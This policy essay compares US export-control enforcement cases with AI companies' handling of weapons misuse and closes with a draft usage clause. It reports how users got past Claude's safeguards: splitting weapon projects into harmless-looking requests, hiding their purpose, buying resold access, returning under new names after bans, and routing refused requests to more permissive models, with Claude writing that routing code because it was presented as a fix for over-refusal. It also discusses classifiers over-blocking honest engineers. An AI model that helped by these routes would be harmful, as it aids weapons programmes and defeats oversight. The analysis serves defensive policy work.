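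Many violations end with a warning. BIS sent 455 warning letters that year and completed 53 civil cases, which brought in $108 million in penalties. The software company Cadence accounted for $95 million of that, so the other 52 cases averaged about $250,000.

The maximum civil penalty under the EAR is a fixed sum per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum rises with inflation and was $364,992 when Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg published *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity*. Exporters can be penalized even for unintentional violations. In that case, 74 shipments went to a listed company because a data entry error kept it out of the exporter's screening system. Wilful violations are crimes, and ChinaTechNews' *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) gives the maximum as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The Arms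 Export Control Act, which authorizes the ITAR, has the same criminal maximum.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. For a manufacturer with customers around the world, this could hurt more than a fine, so the threat is useful even when BIS doesn't carry it out. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, settled a case in February 2026 over exports to a listed Chinese company. According to Dibble's *Export Enforcement Update*, the settlement included a $252.5 million penalty, two compulsory audits and a three-year denial order that BIS suspended.

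Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warns that official training and outreach have slowed at the same time. BIS staff answered 35,516 enquiries by phone and email in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. That increase could be consistent with a slowdown in training, since exporters who can't get training have more reason to contact BIS.

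### A professor, a contractor and a software company

John Reece Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and consulted on an Air Force project to control small military drones with plasma actuators, which use electrically charged gas to change the airflow over a wing. According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Roth* (2011), a Chinese graduate student gained access to the project's weekly reports, and both he and an Iranian student had access to its test equipment. In 2006 Roth also took project reports to China on a lecture tour. The university's export control officer had told him the data was controlled and he couldn't take it abroad. Roth had maintained that the research was in the public domain.

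A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, 15 illegal exports and wire fraud, and the judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. Air Force OSI's *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* calls this the first conviction for a deemed export. Carrying electronic files to China counted as an export even though nobody opened them while Roth was there.

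On appeal, Roth argued that the team was going to test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft first, so the data did not yet relate to a military one. The judges replied that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final goal is a military drone. An AI company could apply the same principle to a user whose first few weeks of work involve only civilian hardware. The company would still have to find out the project's goal, which was stated in Roth's Air Force contract but is seldom documented that way in a chat.

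The judges also held that to prove an exporter acted "willfully", prosecutors must show that the exporter knew the act was unlawful, but not that the exporter knew the item was on the munitions list. The export control officer's warning must have made it hard for Roth to claim ignorance. A clear refusal from a model could have a similar effect, because a user who then disguises the same request can't easily claim they didn't know the rule. A refusal gives this notice only if it states the rule and the rule applies, so a classifier that blocks a parcel engineer by mistake gives none.

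In 2007 ITT Corporation, then the leading maker of night-vision equipment for the American armed forces, agreed to plead guilty to sending technical data to China, Singapore and the United Kingdom without a licence, and to omitting important facts from its reports to the government. The data included information about a filter that protects night-vision goggles from lasers. The company had known for some time that it was breaking the terms of its licences, but did little about it until shortly before it told the State Department.

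The Justice Department's *ITT Corporation to Pay $100 Million Penalty and Plead Guilty* (2007) lists a criminal fine of only $2 million, $28 million in forfeited proceeds and $20 million paid to the State Department. The remaining $50 million was a suspended penalty, which ITT could reduce to nothing by spending the same amount on better night-vision equipment for American forces. Half of the penalty could therefore become investment in ITT's own business. The State Department also barred ITT's night-vision division from defence exports, but according to *ITT Night Vision Debarment*, a notice to exporters, the bar did not cover the rest of the company. The armed forces' need for ITT's night-vision equipment probably explains some of this leniency.

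The Cadence case is closer to what AI companies do, because much of it concerned software that a customer could download. Cadence is a California company that sells tools for designing computer chips. In February 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because the university had used American parts in supercomputers that officials believed were simulating nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer emailed staff the same day that sales to the university would need a licence.

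Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under another name, Central South CAD Center. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists the red flags. The customer's address was 54 Beiya Road, which doesn't exist, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus. Staff also knew that equipment for the supposed customer was on the campus. One employee told colleagues to be careful which name they used because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence's American lawyers noticed the connection only in 2020, after a rule change led them to check customers more thoroughly.

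None of the products was especially sensitive, since some were on the Commerce list only for anti-terrorism reasons and others weren't on it at all. The offence therefore depended on who the customer was. For the civil charges, BIS relied on the broad "reason to know" standard. It also charged Cadence over three other listed companies that could still download software after Cadence had stopped doing business with them. Most of those downloads were useless without licence keys, which Cadence hadn't sent, but BIS still treated them as exports. An AI company that bans a customer but forgets to cancel one of the customer's access keys would make much the same mistake.

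Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025. The Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* lists criminal penalties of nearly $118 million and civil penalties of over $95 million. The two agencies are crediting part of each payment against the other.

### Credit for owning up

Cadence hadn't reported itself, and it got only 20% off its criminal fine for partial cooperation. Bosch, the German engineering company, did report itself over sensors and software sold to Huawei. BIS set its civil penalty at $36.2 million, half the $72.4 million value of the exports. Cadence's civil penalty was slightly more than twice the value of the products in its BIS (2025) settlement. Self-disclosure can't explain the whole difference, because Cadence's staff had concealed a military customer, while Bosch's sensors mostly go into things like phones and cars.

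Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) explains the self-disclosure policy that the Justice Department adopted in March 2026. If a company comes forward voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, prosecutors will generally not charge it unless there are aggravating circumstances. Bosch avoided charges this way. A company that cooperates and fixes the problem but reports it too late can still avoid prosecution by signing an agreement and paying a reduced fine.

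Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, was the first company to get the second kind of deal. Staff at its Russian subsidiary had allegedly concealed that a buyer made anti-aircraft missile systems. The company was already investigating when a journalist contacted it, and it went to the Justice Department only days before the article came out. Prosecutors decided that this was too late for full credit, and the company paid about $976,000 in fines and forfeiture. It also paid the Treasury about $1.5 million.

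Self-disclosure protects a company more than its employees. Universities Space Research Association avoided charges by reporting an employee, Jonathan Soong, who had made an illegal export and then faked evidence that he had checked the buyer. Soong went to prison for 20 months, according to the Justice Department's *In re Universities Space Research Association*. A company that discloses a violation can still be fined. Teledyne FLIR reported 19 alleged violations, some involving thermal cameras, and still paid $1 million (Wise, *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*).

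BIS can be more lenient with a company that didn't know the rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$1.7 Million Penalty for Export Violations* describes an exporter that didn't realise even ordinary goods need a licence when the buyer is on the Entity List. BIS suspended the whole penalty for a year and will waive it if the company trains its staff, audits itself and discloses anything the audit finds.

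### Four weapons projects that used Claude

An AI company can block requests, ban accounts, and share what it learns with the authorities or other AI companies. Anthropic describes four cases from late 2025 and 2026 in which it took most of these steps after users used Claude to help develop weapons or the software that controls them.

| Case | What the users wanted | What Anthropic reports blocking | What the ban left behind |
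|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-87001, Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and two missile programmes | Many requests, but not all | A simulation toolkit that works offline |
| GTG-17001, China | A fire-control specification and a proposal for an anti-torpedo system | No blocks mentioned | Presumably the finished documents |
| GTG-27005, Russia | Software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones | No blocks mentioned | Code in the team's own project files |
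| GTG-17002, China | Software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets | No blocks mentioned, though safeguards flagged some content | Presumably the software, and a second AI model connected to it |

Anthropic found all four projects through its own investigations into suspected weapons development. It doesn't explain what first drew its attention to each one, so outsiders can't tell how many similar projects it might have missed.

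Besides the rocket it test-fired, the Yemeni cell was working on a multi-stage ballistic missile with a target range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and on a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's blocks presumably slowed this work, but Anthropic doesn't estimate by how much.

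The anti-torpedo case is in some ways harder for Anthropic to explain, because the cell in Yemen hid what its software was for, whereas a specification for a weapon's fire-control system is fairly obviously about a weapon. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector, but Anthropic believes the user was connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer and aimed to sell the system to the Chinese navy. Claude drafted a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, then criticised it in the role of a hostile expert, and the user revised the text and asked for another round. Claude also wrote parts of the fire-control software. If the safeguards did let most of this through, the problem wasn't only that the user had disguised the work.

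The Russian freelancers designed their drones to attack without a human decision. A small language model on board could pick targets, including people, and trigger the detonation. The team trained its image-recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards. It claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry, among others, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. The team began using Claude for the project in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had ended that use by the end of August.

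In the other Chinese case, the user built about 16 software modules over 12 versions. The software calculated what an opponent's radars could detect, how well jamming would work and which sites to attack first. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and several air bases. A reviewer who saw only the earlier versions might have mistaken the project for an academic simulation, although software that ranks air-defence sites for attack should already have raised questions. Anthropic used account data and content flagged by its safeguards to link the user to Chinese military research institutions.

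Anthropic says the bans shut down each operation entirely. That seems too strong, because banned users keep the answers they already received. The Yemeni cell has its toolkit, and the user with the Taiwan scenario already had another model running on an internal network. Banned users can also return under new names, as the operator of a platform for virologists did within days. A ban probably sets a team back most when the team still has a lot of debugging to do.

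One clear advantage of Anthropic's approach over export enforcement is speed. Cadence's illegal sales began in 2015 and the case ended in 2025. Roth's trial came about two years after his trip to China. Governments and United Nations panels have usually learned about weapons programmes like the Yemeni one from hardware recovered after it was fired. Anthropic could see the engineering while it was under way and was able to warn others.

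### How well do the safeguards work?

Four cases don't establish how often the safeguards succeed. Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable or new, so they aren't a representative sample. Other companies' disclosures would help if they covered the same kind of misuse, but the ones Anthropic mentions don't. Microsoft wrote in July 2026 about hackers who delivered malware through hotel wifi, and Google and OpenAI have both drawn attention to distillation.

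Anthropic recently launched classifiers for conventional weapons development and high-yield explosives, but its September announcement didn't include error rates. Anthropic's drone-software tests don't provide them either, since they measure what a model can do when nothing blocks it. The company did report 96% accuracy in preliminary tests of its nuclear classifier.

Accuracy alone can be misleading when a classifier looks for something rare. If one request in 10,000 is for a weapon, a classifier that never blocks anything is 99.99% accurate. It would be more useful to report the share of weapons requests that get through and the share of innocent requests that are blocked. The second share should be measured on requests from people who do similar work for ordinary reasons, such as engineers at parcel-drone companies. A classifier could block half of those engineers' requests even if it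 almost never blocks requests about recipes or holiday plans.

The first figure is harder to get, because a company can't count the weapons work it failed to notice. It can instead have testers pose as weapon developers, some asking openly and others hiding their purpose. Anthropic has a similar result from a real case, in which an Iranian user was building surveillance tools. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but did worse once the user had split the work into smaller pieces. A single average over both kinds of request would have hidden that difference.

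Publishing these figures could help a weapon builder decide which company's model to try. A company could limit this risk by giving overall rates for conventional weapons without saying which subjects the classifier handles worst.

### Which practices would carry over

Graded penalties would carry over most easily from export controls. Anthropic already has a range of penalties, but it could tell people more clearly which one to expect. A hunter who asks for help with a rifle stock should get a refusal and perhaps an explanation. A drone company whose engineer breaks the weapons rule once could keep its account if it trains its staff and reports any other violations it finds, much as BIS did with the $1.7 million penalty. An immediate ban makes more sense for someone secretly building a guided rocket, because a warning would only reveal that Anthropic is watching.

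The narrow bar on ITT is also worth copying. If an arms manufacturer's missile engineers break the rules, an AI company could cut off that department and let the accountants keep their access. That works only if the departments have separate accounts and the AI company trusts the manufacturer to keep its engineers off the others. A narrow bar would have been a poor response to the Russian freelancers, a small group who could have moved the drone project to any of their other accounts.

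Credit for self-disclosure suits business customers better than individual users, who can stop the misuse and say nothing. Suppose a startup sells a drone-design assistant built on Claude and discovers that a customer has been arming drones with it. Under Anthropic's policy, developers are responsible for the agents they build, so the startup might worry that reporting the customer would cause it to lose its own account. A written promise of leniency would make the startup more likely to report. The promise should have a deadline like the one that Extreme Networks missed, so that a startup can't wait until the AI company asks questions and then call its answers voluntary.

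Published red flags would help the same startup, because it knows more about its customers than the AI company does. BIS publishes its own list even though weapon builders can read it, and signs like the address and staffing problems in the Cadence case remain suspicious even when everyone knows to look for them. An AI company can publish general signs like these and keep the details of its classifiers private.

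Advance rulings are a good idea for business customers, but AI companies need to issue them faster than the government does. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, and a software team may have rewritten half its code by then. An AI company could answer in about a week and publish a version without names so that firms with similar products don't have to ask. The ruling should protect a customer who described the project honestly, even if a classifier later flags the project. Offering rulings to every individual user, such as someone with a question about a hobby drone, would be far too expensive.

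AI companies could handle appeals better than export law does. Roth's judges could decide whether his data fitted an entry on the munitions list, but the law forbids courts to review whether an item belongs on the list. An AI company's reviewer needn't work under that limit. If a pest-control chemist appeals against a block, the reviewer could conclude that the clause is too broad and pass the case to the people who write the policy. Successful appeals would also help the company find its classifiers' mistakes, though many people who are wrongly blocked will rephrase the question or go elsewhere instead of appealing.

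### Records and customers who want none

Record-keeping is the hardest practice to transfer from export controls, because some business customers sign zero-data-retention contracts, under which the AI company doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. A hospital or a law firm may have good reasons to insist on this, and so may a drone manufacturer that doesn't want hackers to steal its designs from another company's servers.

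When a service retains no data, a classifier can still block a dangerous answer, but the company can't review past sessions, which it would need to do to notice a user who has divided a weapon into harmless-looking parts. The platform for virologists exploited this by using a zero-retention service to conceal its users' questions, and those users kept reaching Claude through such services after the ban. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer its most advanced biology capabilities safely.

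For conventional weapons, refusing all zero-retention contracts would be excessive, since nearly all the customers who want them do work unrelated to weapons. An AI company could offer these contracts by default but keep flagged conversations long enough to investigate them. This would miss projects in which no single request looks bad enough to flag. For customers with access to weapons-related capabilities, such as the British firm with its interceptor drones, the company could require retention as a condition of approval.

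Another arrangement would follow export law, which has the exporter keep the records and provide them when the government asks. A drone manufacturer could store its own conversations with the model for five years and hand over the relevant ones if a red flag appeared. Until then, the AI company would hold no conversations that a hacker could steal. A dishonest customer could delete or alter the files, just as Soong fabricated his checks on the buyer. To detect changes, the AI company could keep a cryptographic hash of each conversation, a short code calculated from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. It couldn't recover deleted text from the hash, but it would know that a conversation was missing and could suspend the account until the customer explained why.

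## Divided requests, intermediaries and open-weight models

A provider can apply a definition of prohibited help only to the requests it receives, using whatever it knows about who sent them and what else they are building. Even if a drone manufacturer handed over every conversation it had had with one model, the records wouldn't include what its engineers had asked another, and a better definition wouldn't fix this. Some users avoid the restrictions by dividing a project into harmless parts. Others buy access through a middleman or run a model that nobody monitors.

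### Parts and wholes

Exporters of machinery have to decide whether to classify the parts or the whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 770*, a set of official interpretations of the EAR, illustrates the rule with ball bearings. An exporter who ships a bearing as a spare classifies it as a bearing. Once the bearing is built into a machine, only the machine's classification matters. The same applies if the exporter ships the whole machine unassembled, with the bearing in one of the crates.

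Two uncontrolled items can also become controlled when combined. A computer with add-on boards that steer a machine tool may need a licence even if neither the computer nor the boards would need one alone. This is probably the closest parallel in export law to a weapon project divided into ordinary requests. If a user asks for a rocket's control software in one session, a simulator in another and sensor code in a third, an AI company could treat the three requests as parts of one project. However, the company would usually have to guess whether the requests were connected, whereas an exporter knows which items belong together.

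The interpretations also offer a way to decide when an unfinished project counts. A rough casting for a military part falls under the same entry as the finished part once its shape, material or function clearly identifies it as that part. A reviewer could apply the same test to half-finished code. A program that only reads an accelerometer has many possible uses, but adding functions that steer towards a moving vehicle and send a detonation signal would identify it as weapon software.

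Some exporters might do the opposite and hide a controlled part inside a harmless product. The EAR generally permits built-in parts but has wording against using them to evade a licence. The *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) warns exporters not to defeat the controls by shipping an uncontrolled product whose "principal element" is a controlled component that someone could feasibly remove or use for something else. An expensive navigation sensor inside a cheap toy aeroplane would be an example. For military items, *22 C.F.R. § 120.11* (2022) is simpler because a listed article generally stays controlled inside an unlisted product, like the gunsight on the tractor. This is the better model for code, so a targeting routine should stay prohibited even if the user surrounds it with thousands of lines of ordinary mapping software.

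### When harmless facts add up

Officials who classify government secrets have argued for decades about whether a collection of harmless facts can itself be secret. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter based on a 1992 article, starts from an Energy Department principle that no one may divide a nuclear secret into parts that are all unclassified, so at least one part must be classified. The chapter concludes that collecting unclassified facts can't by itself produce a secret, and that classifying the collection costs money and damages credibility without stopping an adversary from making the same one. It treats a collection differently if the compiler used expert judgement to choose the facts or added something new.

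President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed a sensitive association or relationship that the items didn't reveal individually. This is more flexible, but officials have to judge when a compilation reveals too much. The chapter mentions a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret, and nobody had a good answer for whether a list of 23 or 499 should be secret.

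An AI company faces the silo problem whenever a user's requests gradually add up to a weapon. The jigsaw principle suggests a partial solution, which is to guard most closely the pieces that a weapon builder needs and few other people do. For an attack drone, that might be the code that guides it over the last few hundred metres before impact. The principle works less well where even that piece has an innocent use, since a film crew may also want a drone that follows a car. Most of a model's work on a weapon would also belong with the chapter's expert compilations.

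### Looking at the whole project

Anthropic compares the problem in biology to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them what the programme was for. A model that receives one task per session has about as little information about the purpose of the work. The Yemeni cell divided its work this way, and a reviewer who read only one conversation could have seen an ordinary question about tuning an autopilot.

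Reviewing the whole account helps only if the project stays in one account. The Iranian user who was building surveillance tools spread the work over free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single member. A reviewer would have had to link the accounts to see the project.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. This is decent evidence that reviewing activity by institution finds work that a message-by-message filter would miss, though Anthropic can't know how many efforts it failed to link to an institution. Staff also had to look through a lot of innocent research to find the efforts with potential for misuse.

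### Diverted goods

In export control, diversion means routing goods through a permitted buyer to a forbidden one. In one of Anthropic's cases, GTG-27006, a user employed a model to help with the paperwork for buying goods that were probably for Russian government and defence customers. The user described themselves as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. They wanted to buy German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a distributor in China. They also wanted several thousand space-grade solar wafers and oxygen systems for aircrew.

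Claude helped find suppliers and intermediaries, wrote requests for quotes in three languages, and drafted tender documents. Automated tools collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender. Anthropic acknowledges that each request looked mundane. The emails to suppliers hid who the goods were for, but the user also had Claude write briefings in Russian for their director that described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls. A reviewer who read the emails and the briefings together would have had little doubt that the purchases were meant to evade those controls.

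Anthropic's usage policy doesn't clearly cover this case, because a magnetometer isn't a weapon and a buyer in Moscow who evades European controls may not be breaking Russian law. Anthropic banned the account for violating both the policy and its regional restrictions, but doesn't say which clause of the policy applied. To cover such cases clearly, a company could forbid help with evading any country's export controls, but it would then have to decide what to do about controls it considers unjust.

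### Resold access

Customers can also reach a model through a reseller, which opens accounts in a permitted country, forwards their requests and sends back the answers. Unlike a German manufacturer whose magnetometer has reached Moscow, the AI provider can still cut off the supply, because every new answer comes from its servers. But the provider may see only an invented identity, whereas an exporter at least learns the name of the first buyer.

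The virologists' platform from Anthropic's biological cases shows how short-lived a ban can be. It served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. Anthropic's classifier had blocked the chikungunya grant application. In May 2026 the company banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other affected AI companies and governments, but the operator was back within days.

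Within weeks the operator was developing the platform again, using subscriptions under new names. The platform now sent biology requests to more permissive models when Claude would probably refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator had presented it as a fix for a model that refused too often. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude edited papers that described the changes to the virus as a loss of function.

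A second reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer had Claude draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus, the classifiers didn't block it. Account-level review is much less useful here than it was with the Yemeni cell, because a reseller's account combines several users and a reviewer can't assume that two messages from it belong to the same project.

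Most customers of such services aren't building weapons. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a market where professors, students, programmers and hobbyists can buy access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. The market survives bans because different people supply the accounts, run the service and find the customers. When a provider closes one service, another can replace it within hours.

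Some customers don't know they are using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's.

### What providers do about resellers

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require users to prove their identity when it detects signs of resale or an unsupported location. These measures have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. According to Qian, identity checks have created a trade in other people's identities, some of it at the expense of people in poorer countries who sell theirs cheaply.

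Filters that screen the content of requests work better than account bans because they apply the same way whoever is asking. A researcher outside the United States spent weeks on work that could have made a bird flu virus more dangerous to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but this result is more encouraging than anything the account bans achieved.

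Honest resellers could check their customers, much as BIS recommends for banks. The checks would add costs for small firms, and they depend on the reseller's cooperation. Anthropic reports that MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, ran a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations for training its own models, and a reseller with that aim has no reason to turn customers away.

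Companies can also share what they find. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's call for coordinated action by industry and policymakers against the unauthorised copying of models through resold access. The virologists' platform is a stronger argument for sharing than a general appeal, because once the platform was sending its most sensitive requests to other companies' models, only those companies could see them. Anthropic warned them but doesn't report what they did in response. Sharing could also lead other companies to ban an innocent engineer whom one company had banned by mistake, so a company should share its evidence as well as the name.

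### Availability in export law

American exporters often complain that if they can't sell an item, a foreign competitor will. Export law lets the government lift a national security control if a foreign source supplies an item of comparable quality in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The president can still keep the control while diplomats try to persuade the other country to adopt it too.

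Open-weight models easily meet the test's requirement for quantity, since anyone can copy them without limit. Whether they meet the requirement for quality depends on the task. The open-weight Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed model in Anthropic's evaluation of hitting a vehicle, so the two weren't comparable on that task. Anthropic warns against mistaking such a gap for safety and expects the gap to close.

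SIPRI notes that software, too, is generally exempt from controls once it is in the public domain or on unrestricted retail sale. It adds that states could not control every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. Somewhat oddly, a company that guards its model's weights can therefore face more restrictions than one that publishes them, although requiring a licence can't undo the release of a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

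The developer of an open-weight model can still publish a usage policy, as Meta did for Llama, but it has no accounts to close and can't see who breaks the policy. When a project uses both closed and open models, the closed model's safeguards cover only part of it. A consultant, probably based in Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design.

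Resold access can also improve open-weight models. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot, which collected Claude's answers to train its own models. Anthropic's research found that a model trained on a stronger one's answers can gain dangerous abilities even if the answers hardly mention the dangerous subject, and the stronger model's safeguards don't transfer with those abilities.

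Open-weight models have fewer countermeasures. Developers can test a model for weapons skills before they publish its weights, and Anthropic calls for research into safeguards for these models. SIPRI proposes that states clarify which uses of AI should require a licence, explain when a model counts as "specially designed" for a controlled item, and add particularly sensitive systems to the shared control lists. Common rules would stop exporters from choosing the most lenient country, but states would be slow to agree on them because the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member. China, where companies publish many of the best open-weight models, is not a member.

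### If a weaker model will answer

One argument against controls on a leading model is that they become pointless, or worse, once a free model is good enough. Someone whom Claude refuses can download an open-weight model and ask again. If that model writes the guidance code, the refusal has protected nobody, and the same classifier has still blocked parcel engineers by mistake. The provider also can no longer monitor the project. Anthropic could investigate the Yemeni cell only because the cell was using Claude.

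Under export law, availability is no excuse for knowingly helping a weapons programme. According to CSET, the American government created its catch-all controls precisely for widely available items. CSET reads the rules against Americans "supporting" certain weapons programmes as applying even when the technology is open source, because they restrict what the person does with it. BIS excludes published material from those rules, which suggests that merely passing the material on is different. The rule against knowing help gives a company good reason not to take part, but it doesn't show that refusing makes anyone safer.

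Having to use a worse model still slows a weapons programme. Engineers have to find more of the mistakes themselves, and they need hardware and skilled staff to run a large model. A year's delay matters a lot to a city that needs that time to install air defences. Some users have behaved as if the substitute were worse. The operator of the virologists' platform had other models available but still made an effort to get Claude back. The Chinese user who wrote the radar-jamming software had a model on an internal network but did much of the design work with Claude.

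This evidence is suggestive at best. Resold access can be so cheap that a user might choose Claude for convenience, and nobody has measured how long any of these projects were delayed. Another case supports both sides. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. The safeguards delayed Zhipu only until it turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model, which its staff considered less well protected.

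The argument from availability is strongest for ambiguous requests. A company could run its drone tests on each new open-weight model and stop blocking ordinary-looking flight code that a free model already writes reliably. Blocking such code mainly hinders honest engineers, because weapon builders can get it from the free model with little delay. Answering also keeps users on the company's service, where it can notice if someone starts adding a warhead to a parcel drone. The company should still refuse a user who is plainly building a weapon, even if other models would help. It should also be slower to relax its rules on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, because even a small advantage over the free model could matter with these weapons.

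## A combined definition tested on example requests

A company that wants to answer ambiguous requests but refuse obvious weapons work needs a rule that its reviewers and classifiers can apply. It could list the forbidden weapons and tasks, forbid help for a harmful purpose, or forbid answers that would make harm much easier. Each approach has had supporters in 2025 and 2026, and each has a weakness that another partly fixes.

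### A list, a purpose test or an uplift test

A fixed list is the easiest rule to apply and the hardest to evade by argument. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes a good argument for keeping such a list short. The article describes tests of public models from four American developers, with an ITAR expert helping to judge the answers. Asked only straightforward questions, every model produced information that was probably technical data for at least one category of the munitions list. The testers didn't build anything from the answers, so they don't know how accurate the information was. The article still opposes blocking everything that the ITAR and EAR control, because that would cripple the models for research, education and business. It recommends strict rules for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest.

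Cybersecurity research shows that a list of prohibited tasks can block safe requests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested how models respond to requests to analyse software flaws, to prove that a flaw is real, and to write code that exploits it. At one threshold for what counts as risky, a rule that allowed all analysis and refused everything else would have stopped all 703 risky requests, but also 157 of the 587 safe ones (27%). Five of the seven closed models refused every request outside analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 used more discretion and did worse in one respect, refusing 93% of the lower-risk requests to prove a flaw but only 76% of the higher-risk ones. A crude list can therefore work better than poor judgement, though weapons engineering may not divide into tasks as neatly as hacking does.

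American criminal law on bomb-making instructions uses purpose and knowledge instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*, it forbids teaching people to make or use bombs only if the teacher intends the information to serve a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient intends such a crime. For exports, SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* combines purpose tests with new control-list entries, and gives integration into fully autonomous weapons as an example of a use that might trigger controls.

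Of the three tests, only a purpose test can separate the two drone engineers when they need identical code. But users can lie about their purpose, and even honest users may get different answers depending on how they phrase a question. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two versions of a question about setting off a pyrotechnic from a distance, both asking for the same information. OpenAI's model o3 answered the more technical version in full and refused the blunter one.

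Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, propose judging the answer instead of the request. Their policy asks whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", for example by giving step-by-step guidance or fixing a fault. In training, the model receives:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The full answer receives a reward of 0.2 and the explanation receives 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation. In a controlled comparison, this method made answers to dual-use requests safer than refusal training did, and the two methods were about equally safe on openly malicious requests.

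In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) also focus on what a model enables people to do. They cite a report that several AI companies added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. They call for a standing forum in which developers and outside security experts decide which capabilities need limits. That would help, because a drone company's policy staff can't be expected to know which step in making a nerve agent is hardest.

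An uplift test can deny help to legitimate experts. GPT-5, trained with the new method, refused to give figures for the pyrotechnic question and offered a generic template instead. A professional who runs firework displays would get the same refusal as a bomber. Users also can't easily predict what will "materially" help them, since that depends on what they already know. OpenAI's policy also still considers the user's purpose, so if a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information it would otherwise provide.

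### A draft clause

The following clause is an original draft that combines the three approaches. No company or government has adopted it.

1. You may not use the model to get forbidden help with a weapon, or let your own customers do so.
2. A weapon is anything that someone has designed, altered or armed to injure people or destroy property in combat or an attack, finished or not. Its weapon parts are the hardware and software that find or track targets, aim, arm, fire, release munitions, guide them, or jam an opponent's sensors. Sporting firearms and general-purpose parts don't count.
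3. Forbidden help is (a) information or code that is peculiarly responsible for making something work as a weapon, or (b) help with designing, making, testing, modifying, repairing, maintaining or operating the weapon parts of a particular weapon, with integrating anything into them, or with obtaining them without a licence that the law requires. Help can fall under (b) even if it relies only on public facts.
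4. You break this rule if you know that the help is for a weapon, or are aware of a high probability that it is. Ignoring or avoiding the facts counts as awareness. We use the same standard when we refuse a request, and we may ask about a project first.
5. We may approve an organisation for a named conventional weapons project, for a fixed period, if the work and the customer are lawful.
6. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, you may not get information or advice that could make a material contribution to building or using one, even if every fact is public and whatever purpose you state. You may not get help of any kind, including clerical help, for a programme that you know is making one. Only a separate written agreement, for government work or vetted safety testing, can allow exceptions.
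7. This rule doesn't restrict scientific, mathematical or engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach, general descriptions of weapons, explanations of published work, history, policy analysis, journalism, fiction, arms control, or routine services such as payroll. These exclusions end where an answer would contain design choices, settings or working code for a particular weapon, or anything that paragraph 6 forbids.

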